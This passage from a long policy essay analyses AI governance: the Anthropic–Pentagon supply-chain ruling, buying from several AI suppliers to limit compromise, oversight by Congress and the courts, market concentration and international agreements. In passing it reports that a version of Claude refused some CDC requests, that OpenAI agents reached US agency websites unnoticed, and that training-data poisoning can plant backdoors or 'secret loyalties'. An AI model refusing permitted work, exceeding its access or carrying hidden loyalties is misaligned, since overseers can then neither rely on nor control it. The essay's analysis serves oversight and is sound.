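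On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under the second law, a procurement security act of 2018. The majority read this law more broadly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good motives make no difference. Anthropic could not alter a running model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department could not use old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she inferred from the law's other terms, such as "sabotage", that it covers only deceit, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

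On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. For now, the two rulings keep Claude out of the department's systems but leave other agencies free to use it.

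### Who should decide what the military may do

The department mainly makes a democratic argument, that voters can remove a president and courts can stop him, but neither chose Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders can't be sure they can rely on a product if its supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The appeals court worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. A similar but milder problem occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix it. A company that can refuse to support surveillance could also later refuse to support the defence of an ally.

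Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. Until recently, they lacked the staff to study everybody's records. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. The same ratio in the United States would require about 1.9 million employees. At Company A's chip cost of $22 a day, AI agents doing the work of that many people would cost about $15 billion a year. They would need 1,900 human supervisors, at one per thousand agents.

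The law on autonomous weapons is also thin. The Pentagon's main rule, first issued in 2012, is a directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A defense secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

A company should not decide how a country defends itself, but "all lawful uses" is a weak limit if Congress has not decided what should be lawful. The contract was also weak protection, because Anthropic could not enforce its terms technically or see how the department used Claude. It would probably have learned of a breach only from a whistleblower or a contractor. It could also have dropped the terms, as it dropped others. If Congress put the two prohibitions into a statute, they would bind every supplier, so the department could not avoid them by switching to a more willing one.

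Congress would also have to deal with the appeals court's reasoning. If a supplier's motives are irrelevant, a developer that trains its agents to refuse unlawful orders might count as a supply chain risk, since it too has arranged for its product to stop working in some circumstances. A statute requiring law-following agents should state that this training is never a ground for excluding a supplier.

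### Buying from several suppliers

Suppose the army buys AI from three developers so that it does not depend on one, and each system has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, for example by a secret loyalty:

- at least one compromised: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%
- a majority compromised: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%
- all three compromised: 0.1³ = 0.1%

An army that buys from three suppliers instead of one is nearly three times as likely to own a compromised system, but less than a third as likely to have most of its systems compromised. Which risk matters depends on how the army connects the systems. If each system runs a third of the drones on its own, a plotter who compromises one may control enough force for a coup. If two of the three systems must approve every attack, the plotter has to compromise two.

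Requiring all three systems to agree would cut the risk of a false attack to 0.1%, but it would leave a 27.1% chance that a compromised system could stop the army from defending the country. Requiring two of the three to agree is a sensible rule for foreign wars. For force inside the country, where a wrongful attack is the greater danger, all three should have to agree.

These figures depend on independence, which suppliers can lose without knowing it. Contractors had built Claude into the products they sold the government, so an agency could buy from three contractors and get the same model from each. Different models may also share training data, so the same poisoned documents could compromise several of them. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 such documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different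 sizes. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, can also reduce independence. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained on lists of numbers written by another model could pick up its preference for owls, provided both started from the same base model.

Each system has a 10% risk of being compromised in every column of the table. The columns differ in how much of that risk comes from a shared source that would compromise all three systems at once. In the middle column, the shared source has a 5% chance of being compromised, and each system's separate risk brings its total to 10%.

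| | Fully independent | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
| A majority compromised | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| All three compromised | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

When suppliers share half their risk, a compromised majority becomes twice as likely and a complete failure about fifty times as likely. Procurement officials should therefore ask where each supplier got its base model and training data, and which company's AI agents wrote its code, and count two suppliers as one if their answers match.

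Having several suppliers gives much less protection against the government as a buyer. A president who wants AI agents loyal to him can write the same demand into every contract and exclude any company that refuses. Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Competition can then work against the public, because companies that accept such demands take business from those that resist.

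### What Congress and the courts would need

Giving Congress access to the logs only helps if it can review them, and they would contain too much text for people to read. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens. At that rate, it would take 16 million people to read everything that 129,600 worker-equivalents write in a day, and 162,000 people to read a 1% sample. Congress would therefore have to use AI, which should come from a different developer and run on chips that the executive does not control.

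Random samples also miss rare abuses. If the agents receive 100 unlawful orders, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one, but it has only a 1% chance of including a single order to rig an election. Reviewers should therefore read every order that concerns elections, journalists, judges, members of Congress or the retraining of agents, and sample the rest.

Forethought wants technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 staff, until it stopped funding the office in 1995. A successor would need the right to run its own tests on any model an agency uses, and engineers with security clearances. Its director should answer to the leaders of both parties, so that a president's allies in Congress can't close an inquiry on their own.

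Judges have even weaker resources. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that its unpredictability helped justify the department's fears. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers tested each Claude model before using it, and that the government's record did not explain why those tests were insufficient. A neutral expert could have given Claude thousands of ordinary military tasks and counted the refusals. Federal judges can already appoint such experts, and since 2015 the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance has been able to call on technical advisers. Courts would need a standing group of experts who disclose their ties to developers.

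### Whether to hand decisions to AI at all

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much people should delegate to AI, regardless of who controls it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe to do so. They reason that if AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, more people will die if humans stay in charge. Mills also cited Amodei's earlier statements that society will want to turn over "life-critical" decisions to AI, and that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

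Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed one.

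Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to supervise AI that builds its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism.

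Amodei's distinction works well for cars but less well for government, where completing a task often means exercising power over someone. An agent that carries out an entire tax audit chooses whom to investigate, weighs the evidence and decides what that person owes. A rule for government should therefore depend on what a decision can do to people. Agents could draft, calculate and search freely, but a named official would have to make any decision to take someone's liberty, property or life.

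Altman's and Wang's position also doesn't address how many people are in control, which is the most important question for a government. A demand for human control would be met even if a president alone commanded 129,600 obedient agents.

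## Whether to spread capability and market power more widely

An obedient AI workforce gives a president or a chief executive much less power over other people if those people have comparable AI too. A government can spread market power, so that customers have several companies to choose from, or it can spread capability, so that many people can use AI about as good as the best. A country with five competing developers has spread market power but not capability if one of the five keeps a far better model to itself.

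### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure market power with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains the method, which is to square each company's percentage share of the market and add the results. A market of many tiny companies scores close to zero and a monopoly scores 10,000. Suppose Company A makes 35% of frontier AI sales and four competitors make 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%:

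35² + 30² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,650

A market with an index of 2,650 is about as concentrated as one split equally among 3.8 companies (10,000 ÷ 2,650). Under American merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), officials lowered that threshold from 2,500 in 2023. They now presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' market shares. If Company A bought its smallest competitor, the index would rise by 350, so the presumption would apply. A merger of the two smallest companies would raise it by exactly 100, which is not enough to trigger the presumption.

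Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of the AI supply chain.

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by usage | One developer with 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies with 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Three companies with 74% | 2,030 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | One company with about 57% | 4,174 |
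| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors | TSMC with 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China with 99% | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | The Dutch company ASML with 100% | About 10,000 |

Concentration is highest among suppliers that American competition law can least reach, because they are foreign companies or under a foreign government's control. The concentration score for models is probably too low because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models, and so leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Google. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) adds that models from different companies may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

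The index also doesn't measure a lead in capability. If Company A builds a much better model and uses it only internally, nobody's share of sales changes and the index stays at 2,650. If Company A then stops selling AI, the index rises to 3,373 but covers only the other four companies, leaving out the most capable developer. Judging by the rise in Remote Labor Index scores between July and November 2026, a company four months ahead of its competitors could have completed about two and a half times as many of the benchmark's projects. Governments should therefore also track how many months the best unreleased model is ahead of the best one that outsiders can use.

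### Why costs favour a few firms

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that AI tends towards monopoly. Training a model is expensive but each answer is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Its customers also generate data that can improve the next version. Cloud providers need huge data centres, and customers find it hard to leave once they have built their software around one provider. Some businesses have said they would not switch even for a 20% discount elsewhere. A company that operates at several stages of AI production can use its strength at one to gain an advantage at another. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications.

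Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that AI does not fit this description. They put the cost of training a leading model at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of running it for OpenAI's customers at about $5 billion. On those figures, a second company serving half the market would raise total costs from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17%, which is a modest price for competition. But the $1 billion leaves out most research. If experiments and failed training runs brought the fixed cost to $5 billion, the second company would raise the total from $10 billion to $15 billion, or 50%.

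Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that competitors can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on training a better model in late 2024, excluding earlier research. Goldstein and Salib estimate that such followers are about six months behind the leaders. They also think user data matters less now that developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on specially designed problems. They would leave the market alone for now, because short-lived profits reward innovation and officials who set prices and standards would have to guess how the technology will develop.

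This is a good reason not to regulate AI prices like electricity prices, but it is less reassuring about power. A customer loses little by waiting six months for a cheaper model, but six months of exclusive access might be long enough to build a secret loyalty into the next model. Goldstein and Salib also deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, which Narechania and Sitaraman consider the most concentrated parts of the industry.

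### What competition law can change

Merger control can stop a company from buying its competitors, but not from outgrowing them. Companies can also avoid a formal purchase, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and licensed its models. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this counted as a merger, then cleared it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in February 2025 that it would keep the 2023 merger guidelines. But a year later a Texas judge struck down a rule that made merging companies disclose more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks Biden FTC's Revamp of Merger Notification Program* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is. A president could therefore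 let a friendly developer buy its competitors, though state attorneys general could still sue. According to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, the EU is revising its own guidelines to give more weight to efficiency, innovation and investment. That may help European developers merge to catch up with American ones.

Separation would forbid cloud providers from owning model developers. Congress similarly barred railways in 1906 from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned a coal mine could ruin other mines by giving them poor service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) uses a mathematical model to find when an AI provider would profit from giving competitors poor service while charging everyone the same price. The calculation assumes one dominant provider, although the market had three large ones in April 2026, so it shows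 that the abuse is possible but not that it is common.

Separation also has drawbacks. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that a combined company invests more in adapting its model to its products, though it loses the freedom to switch to a competitor's model. Google's chips are also among the few that compete with Nvidia's, so a rule that forced Google to split off its chip business might reduce competition where it is already weakest.

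Governments can also impose two lighter duties that leave ownership unchanged. Under a non-discrimination duty, a cloud provider must give competing developers the same prices, speed and access to new chips as its own model team. Under an interoperability duty, it must make its systems work with other providers' so that customers can switch. Britain considered binding rules of this kind. In July 2025, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended investigating Microsoft and Amazon under new powers. Instead, in March 2026 the authority accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on exit fees and interoperability, as Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* reports, and chose to investigate only Microsoft's business software. The law firm Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations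 raises questions* suggests that the authority may be under-using its powers. The EU has gone further with its Data Act, which will ban fees for switching cloud provider from January 2027.

Other cases concern how AI products reach their users. An American judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he barred it from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google has appealed. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

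None of these measures would affect a model that Company A does not sell. A government would have to require the company to give others access to it, which has an American precedent. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) describes a 1956 settlement that made the telephone monopoly AT&T license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Later innovation based on those patents rose by 15% outside telecommunications. The settlement also revealed that AT&T had held back inventions, including the answering machine, for fear of harming its business.

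A similar law could require Company A to give approved outsiders access to its unreleased model once the model was running on a set share of the company's chips. Reserving 1% of the chips for outsiders would provide the equivalent of 4,320 workers and cost about $96,000 a day. Auditors and competitors could use this capacity to look for secret loyalties, and hospitals could use it to find flaws in their own software. The outsiders would use the model on the company's servers, so the company could cut off anyone who misused it.

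Competition law can also hinder safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that developers may avoid joint safety research for fear of an antitrust case. American agencies have withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors and in February 2026 asked for suggestions for new ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The new guidelines should allow developers to share incident reports, test methods and details of security flaws, but not prices. A joint pause would restrict what customers can buy, so it would probably need an exemption from Congress.

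### Public computing and open weights

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run developer would achieve much, because private investors already spend enormous sums and skilled researchers are scarce. Marciniak wants public computing so that universities can test companies' claims without depending on those companies. This would cost far less than a state-run developer. If the 5,448 chips in Britain's Isambard-AI were as fast as Company A's and ran the same model, they could complete about 235,000 test runs a day at a million tokens each. At that rate, it would take 13 days to complete the three million runs without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. California may build a similar public cloud, called CalCompute. SB 53 set up a group to plan it, and the group must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

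Researchers using a public computer still need a model to examine, and the developer may refuse to supply it. If the model's weights are open, anyone can study it, and no company or president can take it away from a newspaper or an opposition party.

By late 2026, open models were good enough for much ordinary work. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much. Open models therefore keep prices down, but they have not caught up with the most capable closed models.

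Open weights also do little to even out the size of AI workforces, because anyone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. Each of Company A's chips produces 2.16 worker-equivalents. If the company published its best model, someone with eight chips would have about 17 worker-equivalents, while Company A would still have 432,000. Seventeen experts might be enough to design a pathogen or hack into a hospital, but they could not compete with a large company or help a legislature check a government department. Publishing a frontier model's weights could therefore increase the risk of misuse much more than it reduced the risk of concentrated power.

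### Who receives the gains

Taxes or public shareholdings can spread the income from AI without spreading the technology. How much they raise depends on how much competition AI companies face. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion but competition holds their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. A 50% tax on those profits would raise $200 billion, or 0.03% of world output. If weak competition let the companies keep 30% of their revenue as profit, the same tax would raise $6 trillion, or 0.9% of world output.

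A government that depends on AI companies' profits has a reason to tolerate monopoly. It would do better to tax profits, land and capital gains across the economy, because in a competitive market most of the benefit of AI goes to customers and to the owners of scarce things such as electricity and building sites. States could also reduce tax breaks for data centres, which may cost states and local governments billions of dollars, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

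The way a government pays out the money affects how much citizens depend on the government. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed roughly half of the payment. Shares that citizens own themselves are harder to take away, though people may sell them too cheaply. Many Russians did so with the privatisation vouchers they received in 1992, and a few businessmen gained control of the companies. A law could give each citizen shares in a broad fund and bar them from selling for a decade or more.

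### The case for keeping AI concentrated

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that spreading AI could permanently end governments' ability to restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. He argues that if governments one day agreed to a halt, they would have to ban training above a compute limit, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip. That becomes much harder if chips spread to thousands of small owners, or if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on a few chips. It becomes nearly impossible once somebody publishes a dangerous model, because governments would then have to monitor every cluster able to run it.

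His premise about chips is sound for now. Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, and Akimitsu's figures for packaging and printing machines show how few suppliers officials would need to watch. The premise about published models is also strong. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone.

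Barnett's premise about algorithms is true, but it weakens his remedy. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Company A trained its newest model on 200,000 chips in about 17 days. At the slower rate, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same number of days 4.8 years later, and at the faster rate, 1.3 years later. Keeping chips in few hands would therefore delay the spread of a given ability by a few years at most, unless governments also restricted AI research. Barnett accepts that governments would have to restrict research and that this would be hard to verify. Goldstein and Salib expect the same falling costs that worry him to protect customers from monopoly.

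Barnett defines dangerous models very broadly, including any model that can substantially help to develop a catastrophic one. OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, so the first dangerous model by this definition may already exist inside a company, where limits on chip sales would not affect it. Barnett also concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But if no evidence could show that it is too soon to restrict AI, officials could also keep a restriction indefinitely, because no evidence could show that it had gone too far.

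Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but the growing political influence of AI companies as reversible. That may be true of lobbying. The weakest part of the argument is that it leaves out the possibility of a chief executive or a president using exclusive access to AI to take control of the state, which would not be reversible. A government that restricts AI to prevent the release of a dangerous model could cause an irreversible concentration of power.

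One of Barnett's proposals would reduce both risks. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and let them rent computing over the internet instead. Many people could then use powerful AI while the hardware stayed where inspectors could find it. But a few cloud companies would decide who got access, and a president could press them to cut off his critics. The policy therefore needs a non-discrimination duty and a rule that only a court can order a provider to cut off a lawful customer.

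### What to share, and with whom

How widely to share a capability depends on how few agents it takes to do serious harm, whether defenders can prepare, and whether the main danger is the capability itself or only one side having it. The entries in the table are judgements based on these tests.

| Capability | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General models well behind the frontier | Anyone, as open weights, after tests with the safeguards removed | Similar models are already public |
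| Frontier models for office work, teaching and programming | Anyone, through a hosted service | The provider can cut off misuse |
| Finding flaws in software | Vetted defenders first, then everyone once repairs are in place | Attackers and defenders want the same information |
| Designing or producing pathogens | A few vetted laboratories, through a hosted service | A handful of agents could do enormous harm |
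| Automating AI research | Several developers, auditors and public institutes, with logs | Exclusive use could hide a secret loyalty, but open release could speed up a dangerous race |
| Political strategy and persuasion | All parties on the same terms | The danger is that only one side has it |

Developers should offer a new model as a hosted service for several months before publishing its weights, because they can't withdraw it after that. Testers should also retrain the model to be as harmful as they can before anyone publishes it, since others will try to do the same afterwards.

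Vetting users gives whoever approves them a great deal of power. A developer could leave out its competitors, and the White House could leave out its opponents. A statute should require the criteria to be published and let rejected applicants appeal to a court. It should also guarantee access for Congress's technical staff, the courts' experts and at least one state government, none of which the president can dismiss.

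## What one country cannot do alone

The country that hosts Company A can audit it, limit officials' use of its agents and switch off a model without asking anyone abroad. Its courts have no such power over a foreign developer of the same size. If that developer loses control of its agents, or publishes a model that can design a pathogen, the harm can cross borders within hours.

How much a country can do alone depends on the danger. A chief executive or president who turns an AI workforce against the state is mainly a domestic problem that domestic law can address. Misuse and loss of control are shared problems because they can harm people in any country.

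| Task | Can the host country do it alone? | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a developer, or limit the government's own agents | Yes | Nothing |
| Stop a model that runs on its territory | Yes | Nothing, though foreign rivals may carry on |
| Keep a dangerous ability out of circulation | No | Every country with a comparable developer withholds it too |
| Track new AI chips | Partly | Sales records from Taiwan and other suppliers |
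| Trace an attack by AI agents | Partly | Logs from foreign companies and governments |
| Slow development for more than a few months | No | Rivals slow down too, and can prove it |

Keeping a dangerous AI ability from spreading is already difficult. Anthropic restricts Mythos because of its hacking skills. But the Chinese commentary *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, beat Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws. One narrow test does not show that the models are equally capable, but a restriction in one country may delay the spread of such abilities for less time than its government expects.

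### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments cannot inspect a frontier developer or order it to stop, and they also depend on the countries that can. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Claude models in June 2026, foreign customers lost access within hours.

Suppose a mid-sized country's ministries rent 20,000 worker-equivalents from Company A. Replacing them with an open-weight model would take about 9,260 chips, at Company A's rate of 2.16 worker-equivalents a chip. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost $162 million a year. The open-weight model would probably be weaker, but the government could keep essential services running on a fraction of those chips.

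A few of these countries have leverage. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply parts of the chip industry that nobody can quickly replace, and the EU can close its large market to developers. Most countries have neither a critical role in the chip supply nor a large market. Qiushi's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. It argues that poorer countries therefore have little say in the rules.

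Governments outside a developer's home country may be the last to hear about an accident. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI's agents had reached websites of two US government agencies without the company noticing. If a developer's agents attacked a foreign hospital, that country's government might first hear of it from the hospital. Governments that buy AI could at least require prompt warnings and notice of a shutdown in their contracts, and several small countries could negotiate those terms together.

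### The argument that limits help a rival

Developers and officials often oppose limits at home because a foreign rival, usually China, would take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The argument needs four premises:

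1. The rival is close enough for a limit to change who leads.
2. The limit slows the domestic developer but not the rival.
3. The lead brings a large and lasting advantage.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the limit prevents.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. Zhou reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came fourth among 189 models ranked by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and concludes that the gap is narrowing. But Zhou picks tests on which Chinese models do well, and American companies have released stronger models since. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so the true gap may be wider than the few months between the public ones.

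Whether the second premise holds depends on the limit. Suppose Company A is six months ahead. An audit that used 2% of its research computing would delay it by about a week a year, if progress is proportional to computing. A 90-day shutdown would use up half the lead. A rule about who may retrain the agents would cause almost no delay, so the racing argument hardly applies to the rules that matter most for preventing a seizure of power.

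The third premise is uncertain, because a few lost months do little harm if followers can catch up cheaply. If AI research speeds up so much that a small lead becomes permanent, the company that holds it also gains the exclusive access that makes a coup possible. A country therefore has more need to limit its own leading company when a lead matters more.

An American victory in the AI race would be worth little if the winning system escaped control. The argument that limits would help a rival win is most persuasive when a limit is burdensome, binds only one side and addresses a danger that the rival would create anyway. It can also discourage both sides from regulating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observed that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be retreating from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other. Krasodomski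 (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes the warnings about AI seriously but objects to using them to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry.

### Chip controls and distillation

The United States tries to preserve its lead by controlling chip exports, but not consistently. By the May summit in Beijing, it had eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. It tightened them again in November. Earlier controls covered only shipments, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule to close that gap (BIS, 2026).

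The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

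Chinese laboratories seem to need the rented chips. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access entirely. But a foreign cloud provider can watch how a customer uses its chips and cut the customer off, which it can't do with chips that China makes for itself. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they built their own supply, which he thought was many years behind.

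Chip controls do not prevent distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The practice is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

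The answer matters for the racing argument. If the American official is right, each American advance also improves Chinese models, so an American slowdown would slow both countries, and protecting American models better against copying would preserve the lead more effectively than moving faster. If Chinese developers could progress nearly as fast without copying, the United States would lose more of its lead by slowing down alone.

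Copying is hard to stop. Suppose a rival wants 10 billion tokens of Company A's answers, which would cost $400,000 at $40 per million. If the rival used 1,000 accounts over 100 days, each account would receive 100,000 tokens a day, or half a percent of what one worker-equivalent produces. Company A would have to identify the accounts from their queries, or from signs that one customer controls them all.

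### Four international arrangements

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear energy. The AI agency would grow out of cooperation between national testing institutes. It would first check whether developers kept their promises, then monitor large data centres remotely, and eventually send inspectors.

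Belfield argues that inspectors can detect the training of a frontier model because it takes a vast number of chips and a great deal of electricity. This answers critics who object that AI is software and cannot be weighed like uranium, but it does not help with a finished model, which fits on a portable drive. An AI agency would also have to move much faster than the IAEA, which began work in 1957 and agreed its standard inspection rules only in the early 1970s. Belfield expected the agency to start with American allies and without China, which would leave out the developers that worry the US government most.

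A second treaty could give countries a reason to accept inspection. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if they followed the AI agency's rules. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country that broke the rules would soon fall behind.

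Countries excluded from such an agreement would resent it, as many resent the nuclear treaty, and would have more reason to smuggle chips or make their own. Belfield answers that export controls already exclude some of them, and that the agreement would give them a way to regain access. The November rule supports his point, because Brazil and Thailand now need licences no matter how well they regulate AI. The offer may tempt China less if its companies do not want the chips that Washington is willing to sell.

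Governments could also build AI together, on the model of Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964. Members invested according to how much they used the network, and their votes depended on how much they had invested. The American share began at about 61%, but the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested in 2025 that an international AI project could borrow from this design. A project with Intelsat's later voting rules would let the other members outvote the United States, which would have the final say in the allied partnership that Belfield prefers.

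The United States has little obvious reason to give up control of a technology in which it leads. Supporters of a joint project can reply that it also led in satellites in 1964, but shared control because other countries' money and ground stations made the network more valuable. However, the Soviet Union stayed out and helped to found a competing network. China might do the same, and the project would then end competition among allies without ending the main race, which is with China.

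In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats instead. They argue that a country that tries to dominate others through AI must expect sabotage. Rivals could corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

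Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project close to a dangerous breakthrough may look the same from outside as it did a month earlier. A rival could start a war over an ordinary data centre, or strike after the developer has already copied the model elsewhere. Defenders of threatening such strikes reply that a threat can deter without being certain, and that countries can agree in advance on what they would not tolerate. But countries would still need to verify that others were keeping to those limits, and the threat of bombing gives every country a reason to hide its data centres.

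### What inspectors could check

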